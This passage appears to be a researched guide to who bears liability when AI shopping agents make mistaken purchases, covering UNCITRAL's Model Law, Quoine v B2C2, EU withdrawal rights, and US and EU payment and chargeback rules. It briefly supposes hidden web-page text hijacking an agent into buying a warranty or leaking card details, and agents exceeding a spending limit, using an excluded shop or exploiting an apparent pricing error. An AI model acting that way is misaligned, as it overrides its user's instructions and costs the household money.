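The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024, tries to fill that gap. It is a template with no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a shopping agent, most of these point to the household. The household needn't have known about the particular step, and it can't escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected. It may still have a claim against the developer, but the Model Law leaves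 such claims to other law.

Article 8, which is optional, softens this. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two things are true:

- The party behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

If the agent books the wrong weekend, the second condition is not met, because the hotel has no way to tell that the weekend is wrong. If the agent orders 40 identical made-to-measure sofas for a private flat, the maker ought to suspect a mistake. If a shop hid text on its product page that hijacked the agent into buying a warranty, the shop plainly knew the purchase was unintended. Article 8 therefore helps with absurd orders and dishonest sellers but does little about ordinary mistakes, which look like ordinary purchases to the seller.

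The first condition may also be hard to meet, because the guide allows a court to consider what information the user had about the system. If the developer gave notice that its agent "can make mistakes", the household might find it harder to argue that it couldn't have expected a mistake. The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, and a shop might try to do so in its standard terms.

### *Quoine v B2C2*: whose knowledge counts

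The best-known court decision on a mistake between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). According to the judgment, Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program. The program could then no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing the orders that normally kept prices on Quoine's exchange realistic.

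B2C2, another trader on the exchange, used software that set its prices from existing orders. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had anticipated that there might be too few orders to work from, so he had programmed in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, Quoine's exchange software wrongly flagged two customers as borrowers who might not be able to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

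B2C2 sued and won, because reversing the mistaken trades was a breach of contract. Quoine's own terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and the court found nothing in Quoine's contracts that entitled it to cancel one.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, explains that this defence applies when one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side is aware of the mistake. If the other side actually knew, the contract is void. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

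According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, four of the five judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They considered the period from the programming until the contract formed, while the trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software.

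The majority found no such knowledge. They also found that the buyers had made the wrong kind of mistake because, according to Asia Law Network, it was an assumption about how the platform worked and not a mistake about a term of the contracts. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those prices. Such a trader would fairly obviously have thought they were a mistake.

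The majority's test depends on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so it made sense to examine his reasons. A language-model agent has no comparable programmer. The developer doesn't know about the household's trip, and the household doesn't know how the model will respond to a given web page.

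Suppose an airline mistakenly lists the $180 flight for $18 and the household's agent buys it while everyone is asleep. The household knew nothing about the mistake, and the developer knew only in general that its agents look for low prices. But the agent's log might contain the line "this looks like a pricing error, so buy before it changes". A court might treat that line as the household's knowledge, as nobody's knowledge, or as a reason to adopt Mance's approach. UNCITRAL considered a rule for such cases based on a system's design and the circumstances in which it was put to use, but left the question to judges.

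### When the agent goes beyond its instructions

Suppose the household has told its agent to pay no more than $8,500 for the car, and the agent agrees to $8,800.

If a friend, rather than an AI agent, negotiated a purchase for a household, agency law would determine whether the household was bound. The friend has actual authority to do what the household has allowed. A friend who goes further can still bind the household through apparent authority, if the household's own words or conduct gave the seller good reason to think the friend had permission. For example, a household that tells the seller "deal with him, he's buying for us" can't rely on a limit it mentioned only to the friend. If the friend had neither actual nor apparent authority, the seller can usually claim against the friend.

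Agency law doesn't fit software well. The seller can't sue the software, and Proskauer warns that the industry's use of the word "agent" does not imply an agent in the legal sense. If a court treats the software as a tool instead, the household is probably worse off, because the $8,800 message is then the household's own and the secret limit is a private intention the seller couldn't have known about. On either approach, a seller who didn't know about the limit has a good claim to a contract.

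A seller who has read a mandate that stops at $8,500 can't reasonably believe that the agent may pay $8,800. But that seller also learns the household's top price. AP2 can hide the limit from a shop, but that doesn't help with the car, because the agreement comes before the payment. An agent negotiating by message does better to tell the seller that it can't commit without approval, without disclosing the limit.

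The household can also bind itself afterward. If it learns about the $8,800 and collects the car anyway, it has probably ratified the deal, meaning it has adopted the agent's act as its own. A household that wants to object should do so as soon as it reads the agent's report and before anybody drives the car.

### What courts have not yet decided

In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a shopper who sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon's site is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers under a federal anti-hacking statute, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity under that statute. The court did not decide whether an agent's order binds the shopper in contract, and it noted that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

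It is unsettled whether a user is bound by a purchase their agent makes after badly misreading an instruction. Proskauer imagines someone who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. The tool theory suggests that the user has bought them, at least if the shop had no reason to be suspicious. But according to UETA's comments, the intention behind a machine's contract comes from its "programming and use", as though one party did both. A developer might program its agent to favour a shop that pays the developer, which the user never intended. Proskauer doubts that a small conflict of this kind would let the user shift responsibility to the developer, but thinks a larger one might raise harder questions.

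Another question is which of the seller's terms bind a buyer who never saw them. Online shops usually defend harsh terms by arguing that the customer had a chance to read them and went ahead. Patel thinks this defence is weaker when an agent went through the checkout, because the customer wasn't there. He still expects courts to be reluctant to strike out standard terms wholesale. A good test case would be a household whose agent bought a cheap water filter and, by doing so, signed the household up for monthly refills.

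On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would not settle these points. The proposal starts from the position that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. But according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), it leaves the validity, formation and effect of contracts to national law. The courts of 27 countries would therefore decide separately who pays when an agent misreads an instruction, and the household's hotel, airline and sofa maker may be in three of those countries.

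## Which purchases a consumer can cancel

Consumers in the EU have a right to withdraw from online purchases of most goods and many services. But the household's four errands (the hotel room, the flight, the made-to-measure sofa and the privately sold car) would all fall outside it, each for a different reason.

An agent that asks only before irreversible actions therefore has to know the cancellation rule and its exceptions, and both vary by country.

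### How the EU's 14 days work

Article 9 of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase. For goods, the period starts when the consumer, or someone the consumer has named, receives them. For services, it starts on the day the contract is made.

An agent should report the services it buys more promptly than the goods. A parcel reminds the household that its agent has bought something, but if the agent signs a broadband contract, the 14-day cancellation period runs even though nothing arrives.

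When one order arrives in several parcels, the withdrawal period starts when the last item arrives. If the agent buys six dining chairs in one order, the household has 14 days after the sixth chair arrives. If it buys two from each of three shops, the household has three separate deadlines. For regular deliveries, the period starts when the first one arrives, so a household that subscribes to cat food can't withdraw if the cat stops eating it in week five.

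Suppose the agent orders a lamp for €120 plus €5 for standard delivery, and it arrives on 3 March:

1. The household has until the end of 17 March to tell the shop that it is withdrawing. Any clear statement will do, and it only has to send the statement by then.
2. It then has 14 days to send the lamp back.
3. The shop must refund the full €125 within 14 days of hearing from the household, to the original means of payment. It can hold the money until it has the lamp or proof of posting.

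The household normally pays the return postage, say €9, unless the shop didn't mention this beforehand. The purchase is therefore compensable, and the mistake costs €9. If the agent had chosen express delivery for €12, the shop could keep the extra €7 and the mistake would cost €16.

With the error rates used earlier for spending limits, asking about the lamp would save 16 cents on average and cost 50 cents. Asking about a lamp made to the household's own design at the same price would save up to €2.25. So the agent should ask only about the custom lamp, provided that somebody would open the ordinary lamp's parcel in time to cancel.

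The household may also lose money by handling the lamp too much. It can switch the lamp on to see how it works, as it might in a shop. If it uses the lamp for ten days and scratches the base, the shop can claim for the lost value.

If a shop never tells the consumer about the withdrawal right, the consumer has another 12 months to use it, and the shop can't claim for any value the goods have lost. If the shop tells them late, they have 14 days from then. The directive does not address a shop that gave this information only to an agent. A household could argue that nobody had told "the consumer" and that it therefore had the extra 12 months, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

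A consumer can also withdraw an order that the shop has not yet accepted, which is useful in countries such as Germany, where an order binds the buyer even before the shop accepts it. Withdrawing from a purchase ends linked contracts too, such as a warranty that the shop arranged for the lamp.

### The withdrawal button

The directive makes the consumer prove that they withdrew, which has been the weak point in this procedure because an email to a returns address might go unanswered. Since 19 June 2026, a new Article 11a has required traders who sell through an "online interface" to provide a withdrawal function there too.

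The text from the Council of the European Union sets out two steps for withdrawing from a contract. The consumer first opens a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, and gives their name, identifies the contract and provides an electronic address for the reply. They then press a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal". The trader must promptly send an acknowledgement that records the content, date and time of the withdrawal, which gives the consumer evidence of it.

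William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day (Part 3)* explains that, under the directive's non-binding Recital 37, a trader can't demand further authentication from a customer who has already logged in, and customers shouldn't have to download an app to cancel something they bought elsewhere. Consumers can still withdraw by form or email, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*.

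This should suit agents because the labels are predictable, the function must stay available throughout the period, and an agent that spots its own mistake could withdraw within minutes. However, the household may be unable to undo a withdrawal. If the agent cancels the wrong lamp order, the shop doesn't have to sell the lamp again at the old price, so the agent should usually ask before it presses the second button.

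It is less clear where the withdrawal function belongs when an agent has ordered by exchanging messages with the shop's software. Mondaq's *EU Withdrawal Buttons Required For Consumer Online Contracts From June 19, 2026* points out that traders remain responsible for the function when they sell through a third party's platform. That suggests a shop must still provide it when the sale happens in a chat app, but Article 11a is written for a consumer looking at a screen.

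The withdrawal function also depends on national law. Belgium had not yet changed its law when Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* described the coming requirement. A seller needs the function only for contracts that carry a withdrawal right, so if it is missing, the purchase may be final or the shop may be breaking the law.

### What the right leaves out, and why

Article 16 lists the exceptions. Most of them protect a seller who would have trouble selling the same thing to somebody else.

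The directive excludes goods made to the consumer's specifications and clearly personalised goods from the right to cancel. A sofa built to fit one household's alcove is excluded, for example, because it may not fit anyone else's. Not every made-to-order sofa is excluded, since European Commission guidance says that choosing among a trader's standard options, such as colours, does not make goods personalised. An agent that chooses a standard green fabric therefore keeps the consumer's right to cancel, but it probably gives up that right if it sends the alcove's measurements.

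In *Möbel Kraft*, a 2020 case about a fitted kitchen, the EU's highest court ruled that a consumer has no withdrawal right for made-to-specification goods, even if the seller has not started making them. Some makers will still agree to cancel before they cut the fabric, but a household would be relying on their terms or goodwill.

Consumers cannot cancel purchases of perishable goods, because the goods may spoil on the way back. They also cannot cancel once the delivered goods have mixed inseparably with something else, such as heating oil added to a half-full tank. Nor can they cancel purchases of single newspapers and magazines, which lose most of their value within days, but they can cancel subscriptions.

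A household can return sealed goods until it breaks the seal. The hygiene exception covers goods that a shop can't resell once someone has opened them, such as a toothbrush. Courts read it narrowly. In a 2019 German case, the EU court ruled that a consumer who had removed the protective film from a mattress could still return it, because the seller could clean the mattress and sell it again. Sealed films, music and software have their own exception because someone could copy the disc before returning it.

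EU law gives consumers no right to withdraw from a hotel booking, because of an exception for services with a fixed date. The exception also covers car hire, catering and leisure activities, such as a concert on Saturday. The directive's preamble explains that the trader sets aside capacity that may be difficult to fill if the customer withdraws. The household can cancel its $600 room, the most easily reversible of its errands, only because the hotel sold it a rate that allows cancellation. If the agent had picked the hotel's cheaper prepaid rate, the household might have lost the whole price even if it cancelled immediately.

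Other exceptions stop buyers from gambling at the seller's expense. A consumer who could return gold coins a week after buying them would keep them if the price of gold rose and return them if it fell. The directive therefore excludes goods and services whose price depends on financial markets that the trader can't control. A similar exception covers wine ordered long before delivery.

Financial services have a separate 14-day right with the same limit. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* shows that this right excludes foreign exchange, shares and travel insurance that lasts less than a month. If an agent adds a week's travel insurance to a flight booking, the household can't withdraw from the insurance either.

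Consumers also cannot cancel purchases made at a public auction, because the seller would have to find the other bidders again. But the directive defines a public auction as one that consumers can attend in person. Timed bidding on a website does not normally qualify, so an agent that wins a lamp from a trader there can usually send it back.

An agent that can't identify the exact exception could ask whether the seller could easily sell the same thing to somebody else next week. This test will give the right answer for most goods, but it is much less reliable for travel.

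### Flights, trains and buses

Article 3 excludes passenger transport from nearly all of the directive, so it is not on the list in Article 16. The order-button rule still applies, but a passenger who clicks the button has no statutory right to withdraw, even if the flight is ten months away and the airline could resell the seat.

Any right to cancel must come from the fare conditions or the airline's policy. The household's $180 fare has no such right, so in Europe the purchase is irreversible as soon as the airline accepts it.

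If a hotel and flight booked together count as a package, a separate EU directive lets the traveller cancel before the trip starts in return for a reasonable termination fee. Close to departure, that fee could be most of the price. Even so, an agent that splits the trip between two sites to save $20 could give up this right to cancel.

### Rights that end after the purchase

The household can also lose its withdrawal right by something that happens after the contract, or by ticking a box during checkout. The main cases are:

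| Act | Effect on the withdrawal right | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing to immediate delivery of digital content, such as an e-book** | It ends once delivery starts, if the buyer acknowledged losing it and the shop confirmed this | The agent, at checkout |
| **Asking for a service to start at once** | The household pays for what it has used, and the right ends when the service is complete | The agent, at checkout |
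| **Breaking a hygiene seal, or the seal on a film or software** | It ends | The household |
| **Using goods more than necessary to test them** | It survives, but the refund may shrink | The household |

If an agent orders an €80 translation of a birth certificate for a household and asks for nothing else, the order is binding, but the household has 14 days to cancel it. If the agent also ticks "please start immediately" and acknowledges the consequences, the translator may finish in an hour, after which the household can no longer cancel and owes the full €80.

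An agent that asks only before irreversible actions should stop at the tick box that waives the right to cancel, which a web-browsing agent may treat as just another field to fill in. Sometimes the agent can leave the box empty instead, but the shop may then withhold the e-book for 14 days or refuse the sale.

As with the order button, it is uncertain whether an agent's tick counts as the consumer's own. If it doesn't, a consumer who withdraws from an e-book purchase owes nothing, even for the chapters they have read.

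The household decides whether to break a seal, but the agent can help by mentioning the seal in its purchase report, with a line such as "Don't open the inner packet until you've checked the size."

### Streaming subscriptions

For some digital purchases, a consumer who agrees to an immediate start can still withdraw. The broadcaster Sky Österreich required online subscribers to agree that streaming would start within the 14-day withdrawal period and that they would therefore lose their right to withdraw. An Austrian consumer association challenged the term.

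The case depended on whether Sky supplied digital content or a digital service, because only digital content has an exception to the right to cancel that takes effect when delivery starts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Streaming subscriptions* (2026) reports that the judges asked whether the offering was dynamic. A service that tracks what its users choose and recommends programmes accordingly does more than supply specific content. Sky's appeared to be such a service, though the Austrian court had to make the final check. If so, its customers would keep their 14 days to cancel, whatever they had agreed to.

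They would still have to pay for what they had used. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that the amount should normally depend on the length of use, but could depend on the value of what the customer had watched. Mondaq's *CJEU Ruling* notes that the calculation can take account of a programme's price outside the subscription. Ten days of a €30 monthly sports package would cost about €10, but Sky might ask for more if the household had also watched a match that sells separately for €20.

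The European Commission proposed a simpler rule in November 2026. Consumers would have one month to cancel an audio or video subscription but would have to pay for that month, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU Consumer Law Gets A Trim* (2026). If an agent bought a €12 monthly subscription by mistake, a household that cancelled on day ten would pay €12, instead of about €4 under the current rules. A household that noticed the mistake on day 20 would be better off, because today it would have missed the deadline.

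For longer subscriptions, the fee would be the average monthly price over the whole term, so introductory offers would need particular care. If an agent signed up for three months at €1 a month followed by nine at €12, cancelling in the first month would cost €9.25. The proposal still has to pass through the European Parliament and the Council, and Lewis Silkin warns that it may change.

### Business buyers and private sellers

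The withdrawal right applies only when a person buys from a trader for purposes outside their work. A company whose purchasing agent orders the same €120 lamp from the same shop has no statutory right to withdraw. It can use the shop's returns policy if there is one that covers business customers.

A freelancer may use one agent for both personal and business shopping. The directive's preamble treats someone whose purchase serves both purposes as a consumer if the business purpose is not the main one. An agent that charges a family laptop to the business card, or enters a company name on the delivery form, could make it harder for the household to argue that it bought as a consumer.

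The right to cancel doesn't cover the car because its seller is a private person. If the sale is on an online marketplace, the marketplace must tell the buyer whether the seller is a trader and, if not, that EU consumer rights don't apply. An agent can easily check this notice, but the marketplace relies on the seller's own declaration, and a dealer might not declare that they are a trader.

The household might be able to cancel if it bought from a dealer instead. If the dealer runs an online sales scheme and the whole deal is made at a distance, the household has 14 days from delivery to tell the dealer that it is withdrawing, and then up to 14 more to send the car back. It would have to pay for the car's return and might owe money for the miles driven. An agent comparing an $8,200 private sale with an $8,500 dealer's price should mention that the extra $300 would also buy a right to withdraw.

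### The UK

The UK adopted the same rules while it was in the EU and has largely kept them. Its 2013 regulations give consumers 14 days to cancel, with similar exceptions for made-to-measure goods, dated hotel bookings and passenger transport. A British household would therefore get much the same answers for its four errands as a French one.

British shops don't have to provide the new withdrawal function to British customers, but they must provide it to customers they target in the EU. Mondaq's *EU Withdrawal Button, UK Subscription Rules, And Data Protection Risks* reports that UK subscription rules under a 2024 Act will start in spring 2027, after repeated delays. The rules will cover contracts that renew automatically, including free or discounted trials that turn into paid subscriptions.

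Under the Act, a consumer will get a 14-day cooling-off period at the start and another when a trial turns into a paid contract. The second period would help a household whose agent signed up for a free month and did not cancel before it ended.

### The US

The US has no general right to cancel an online purchase. Americans return many online purchases, but mostly because shops choose to allow it. Whether a household can send back a lamp its agent bought therefore usually depends only on the shop's returns policy, which may allow 90 days or no returns at all. Some states require a shop that hasn't displayed its policy to accept returns for a limited time.

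The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a Cooling-Off Rule that lets consumers cancel some sales within three business days. It covers sales at the buyer's home and at temporary locations such as hotel conference rooms, but not sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone. Many people mistakenly believe that it covers online purchases, and an agent that relied on it for one would make the same mistake.

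The US Department of Transportation requires airlines to offer one of two options on flights booked at least seven days before departure. The airline must either hold the seat at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking. If the airline chooses to allow cancellation, it must refund even a "non-refundable" fare when the customer cancels in that time.

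The household may therefore be able to cancel its $180 flight for a full refund within a day of booking, whereas the same purchase in Europe would be final. With that one-day window, an agent can buy a cheap ticket at three in the morning and report it at breakfast, leaving someone time to check the dates and cancel if necessary.

The rule binds airlines but not travel-booking sites. Many of those sites offer something similar, but an agent that books through one to save $4 may give up the day of free cancellation. The rule also doesn't cover tickets bought less than seven days before departure. An agent that asks only before irreversible purchases should therefore ask before buying a last-minute fare, though it could buy the same fare a month ahead without asking.

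US subscription rules mostly concern stopping future payments. In 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis.

An older federal statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, still requires companies that sell automatic renewals online to get the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Several states have stricter requirements. But canceling a $12 subscription after the second payment doesn't refund the $24 already paid. The household would have to ask for a refund or dispute the charges.

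### The four errands, with their deadlines

The table applies these rules to the household's purchases, with two variations. It assumes that the sellers have done nothing wrong and won't make an exception. The $150 for return delivery is illustrative, and the car's figures come from the earlier example in which the seller finds another buyer at $7,700.

| Purchase | When the household can cancel | Cost of cancelling in time | Remaining loss otherwise |
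|---|---|---|---|
| **Refundable hotel room, $600** | Until two days before arrival, under the hotel's own terms | Nothing | $600 |
| **Non-refundable flight, $180, in the EU or UK** | Never | – | $180 |
| **The same flight in the US, direct from an airline that refunds within the 24 hours** | Within 24 hours, if departure is at least seven days away | Nothing | $180 |
| **Made-to-measure sofa, $2,400** | Never, unless the maker's terms allow it | – | Up to $2,400, less its second-hand value |
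| **A standard sofa at the same price, in the EU or UK** | Within 14 days of delivery | About $150 to return it | Up to $2,400, less its second-hand value |
| **Used car from a private seller, $8,200** | Never | – | $500 plus the seller's expenses |

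## Whether refunds and chargebacks undo an agent's mistake

A household that can't cancel its agent's purchase may still ask the card company for its money back. This chargeback works fairly well when a shop never delivers, but much less well when the agent made a mistake, because the shop has usually sent exactly what the agent ordered.

### A returned payment can leave the debt in place

Three things can happen after a bad purchase, and any of them can happen without the others:

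- **The contract ends**, because the buyer has a right to cancel or the seller agrees to it.
- **The payment goes back**, usually because the bank takes the money from the seller.
- **Somebody makes good the loss**, such as the agent's developer or a card company that has promised to cover mistakes.

Suppose the household disputes the $2,400 charge for the made-to-measure sofa and its bank returns the money. The bank has ruled only on the card payment. The contract still exists, so the maker can sue for what it is owed. If the developer reimburses the household $180 for a flight on the wrong date, the airline still keeps the fare and the ticket remains valid.

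If an agent confuses these events, it might order another sofa when it sees $2,400 back on the card, and the household may end up owing for both.

### Debit cards and credit cards in the US

The US rules depend on how the agent pays. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official comments.

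Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exclusion even to a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

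It probably wouldn't help the household to argue that software isn't a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. If the developer counts as the person, the household gave the developer access to its account. If nobody else was involved, the household made the transfer itself, using the software as a tool.

The household has a better claim when a thief makes the payment. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into revealing the card number and a stranger uses it, the payment looks unauthorised. The household's loss would typically be at most $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*. It is less clear who bears the loss if the text makes the agent send the money, because the thief never has the card.

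Regulation Z uses a broader idea of authority. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, credit card use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. State law decides whether the user had authority. But a comment again makes the cardholder liable if someone they allowed to use the card uses it in ways they didn't permit.

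A cardholder can also create authority by paying bills without objecting. In a case on FindLaw, an employee charged purchases to a company's American Express card without actual or implied authority. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the company had still given the employee apparent authority by repeatedly paying statements that listed the charges. A household that pays its statements without reading them could have similar trouble objecting to an agent's later purchases.

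### When the goods are wrong

Regulation Z also lets credit cardholders dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives examples such as the wrong goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. Cardholders don't have to complain to the seller first, and they can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates.

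"As agreed" refers to the agreement with the seller. If the agent orders size 8 when the household wanted size 9, and size 8 arrives, the seller has delivered as agreed.

The household may have a better case under the words "not accepted" if it refuses the parcel at the door, but the CFPB's example is of a consumer who refuses goods that don't comply with the contract. Refusing goods that do comply is normally a breach of contract, so the shop could claim damages even if the card issuer returned the money.

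The deadline can also pass before the goods arrive. The issuer must receive written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. Suppose the sofa maker takes the full price on 5 January and the statement goes out on 31 January. The notice is due by 1 April, but a sofa that takes 14 weeks won't arrive until 13 April. Card network rules often allow longer.

A separate part of Regulation Z lets a cardholder raise their claims against the seller with the card issuer, up to the amount still unpaid on the card for that purchase. The cardholder must first try to settle the matter with the seller. In most cases, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place. This right creates no new claim, so the issuer owes nothing if the seller did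 nothing wrong.

The design of an agent's wallet can remove some of this protection. The CFPB applies the rule on undelivered goods to a payment intermediary only if the credit card funds the full amount of the particular purchase when the consumer makes it. If the household loads $50 onto a separate agent balance and the agent spends it a week later, the rule doesn't apply.

Kiplinger passes on advice from Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, to give an agent a dedicated checking account with a limited balance. This caps the loss, but Regulation E provides no equivalent right to dispute a charge for the wrong goods, so the household would have to rely on the card network's rules. That is a reasonable tradeoff for groceries, but a credit card would be safer for the sofa.

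### Wires and company accounts

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers and other commercial payment orders, so it matters to companies whose agents pay suppliers. Every state has adopted it in much the same form.

A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code and a callback. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. Article 4A makes an exception if the customer can prove that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through its own people or systems. A company that gave its agent the codes would struggle to use that exception.

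Companies can also have less protection on credit cards. The $50 cap on unauthorised use covers business cards, but the CFPB lets an issuer and an organisation with ten or more employee cards agree on different terms.

### The EU rule on unauthorised payments

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The payer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

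The payer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card. They cover all of it if they acted fraudulently, or broke their security duties deliberately or through gross negligence. But if the provider didn't require strong customer authentication, the payer loses nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

This gives a household somewhat more room to argue than US law does. A record that somebody used the right card and codes is not necessarily enough to prove consent. If the household and its bank have agreed that the household gives consent by signing a mandate, a payment outside the mandate arguably lacks consent. But if the household registered its card with an agent and mentioned the limit only in a chat, the bank will have a good argument that the payment was authorised. Giving the agent a banking password is riskier still, because the bank may call that gross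 negligence.

The directive also gives payers a refund for some payments they authorised. It applies when a payment goes through the seller, the authorisation didn't fix the exact amount, and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to ask. The refund could help if a hotel adds an unexpected charge to a card the agent left as security, but not if the agent books the wrong hotel.

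European cardholders mostly rely on the card networks' rules and national law when the goods are wrong. In the UK, a credit card provider shares liability with the seller if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, but only for a breach of contract or misrepresentation by the seller.

### Two wrong pairs of shoes

Suppose the household tells its agent to buy running shoes in size 9 for less than $120. The agent buys trail shoes for $110, but the household wanted shoes for running on roads. The purchase is within the mandate, and the shop sends the shoes the agent ordered.

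In another version, the agent buys the right road shoes, also for $110, from a shop the household had told it never to use.

| Claim | Trail shoes, within the mandate | Road shoes from the excluded shop |
|---|---|---|
| **The payment was unauthorised, under US law** | Fails | Usually fails, because the household gave the agent the means to pay |
| **The payment was unauthorised, under EU law** | Fails | May succeed if the exclusion was part of the consent agreed with the bank |
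| **The shop didn't deliver as agreed** | Fails | Fails |
| **The household can return the shoes** | Yes, if the law or the shop's policy allows it | Yes, on the same condition |
| **The developer owes compensation** | Doubtful, because the instruction was vague | Stronger, because the agent broke a clear instruction |

The household normally bears the loss on the trail shoes. If it can return them, it loses the postage, and if it can't, it loses $110 minus their resale price. If the shop had sent size 8 by mistake, the dispute would have succeeded and the shop would normally have paid. The card issuer credits the customer first and then recovers the money through the shop's bank.

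If the agent buys from the excluded shop, the household has a legitimate complaint but will probably still have to pay the shop, which didn't know about the exclusion. The household could try to recover the loss from the developer, though the developer's terms may limit its liability. Mondaq's overview notes that US payment law does not settle such disputes, which depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. If a wallet provider had agreed to block the shop but let the payment through, the household could also have a claim against the provider.

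The same overview describes a harder case, in which an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could reasonably argue that an instruction to buy a ticket implies a usable one. That argument might succeed against the developer, but a card dispute would be much weaker because the airline supplied the flight it sold.

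### What Visa and Mastercard changed in 2026

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Mondaq's overview, a company that provides these payments must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce controls that match them and keep records.

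TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* adds that the provider must keep order confirmations for 120 days and have the cardholder acknowledge responsibility. It quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", so the household can't win a dispute just by showing that the agent chose the shoes. If the 120 days run from the order, the confirmation of a flight booked in January could be gone before the trip in June.

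Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a consumer's account and authorisation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In March 2026, Mastercard and Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, The Paypers reported. A bank can use Agent Tokens to recognise an agent and a signed mandate to check what the agent was allowed to do, but neither gives the cardholder a new reason for a refund.

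To file a chargeback, a bank has to put the complaint into one of the card network's categories. After Visa announced its first live European agent purchases in July 2026, TinyFish found no category for agent mistakes in either network's public guides. A customer whose agent misread the word "road" has to say either that the purchase was unauthorised or that the shop sent the wrong thing, and neither is true.

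*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, describes the split of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. That is a fair description of disputes between the companies. It probably overstates the uncertainty between cardholders and their own banks, because existing rules mostly settle those disputes against the cardholder.

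### American Express's cover for agent mistakes

Fortune (2026) reported that American Express promised on 14 April 2026 to protect customers from erroneous purchases by registered agents. Customers would get their money back even if the seller had done nothing wrong.

The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
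- The agent must be registered and must use the company's developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions.
- The purchase must deviate from those instructions, or be some other eligible error.
- The customer must first start a return with the merchant, where that is possible.

American Express's cover for an agent's mistake includes the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the mistake. The company may reject claims over instructions that are subjective or impossible to verify, and it can change the terms at any time.

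The household would probably have a claim for the shoes from the excluded shop if the exclusion was in the instructions American Express received. It would have no obvious claim for the trail shoes unless the word "road" was in those instructions. It would also have no obvious claim if the agent recorded the wrong flight date and somebody approved it, because the purchase would match the record.

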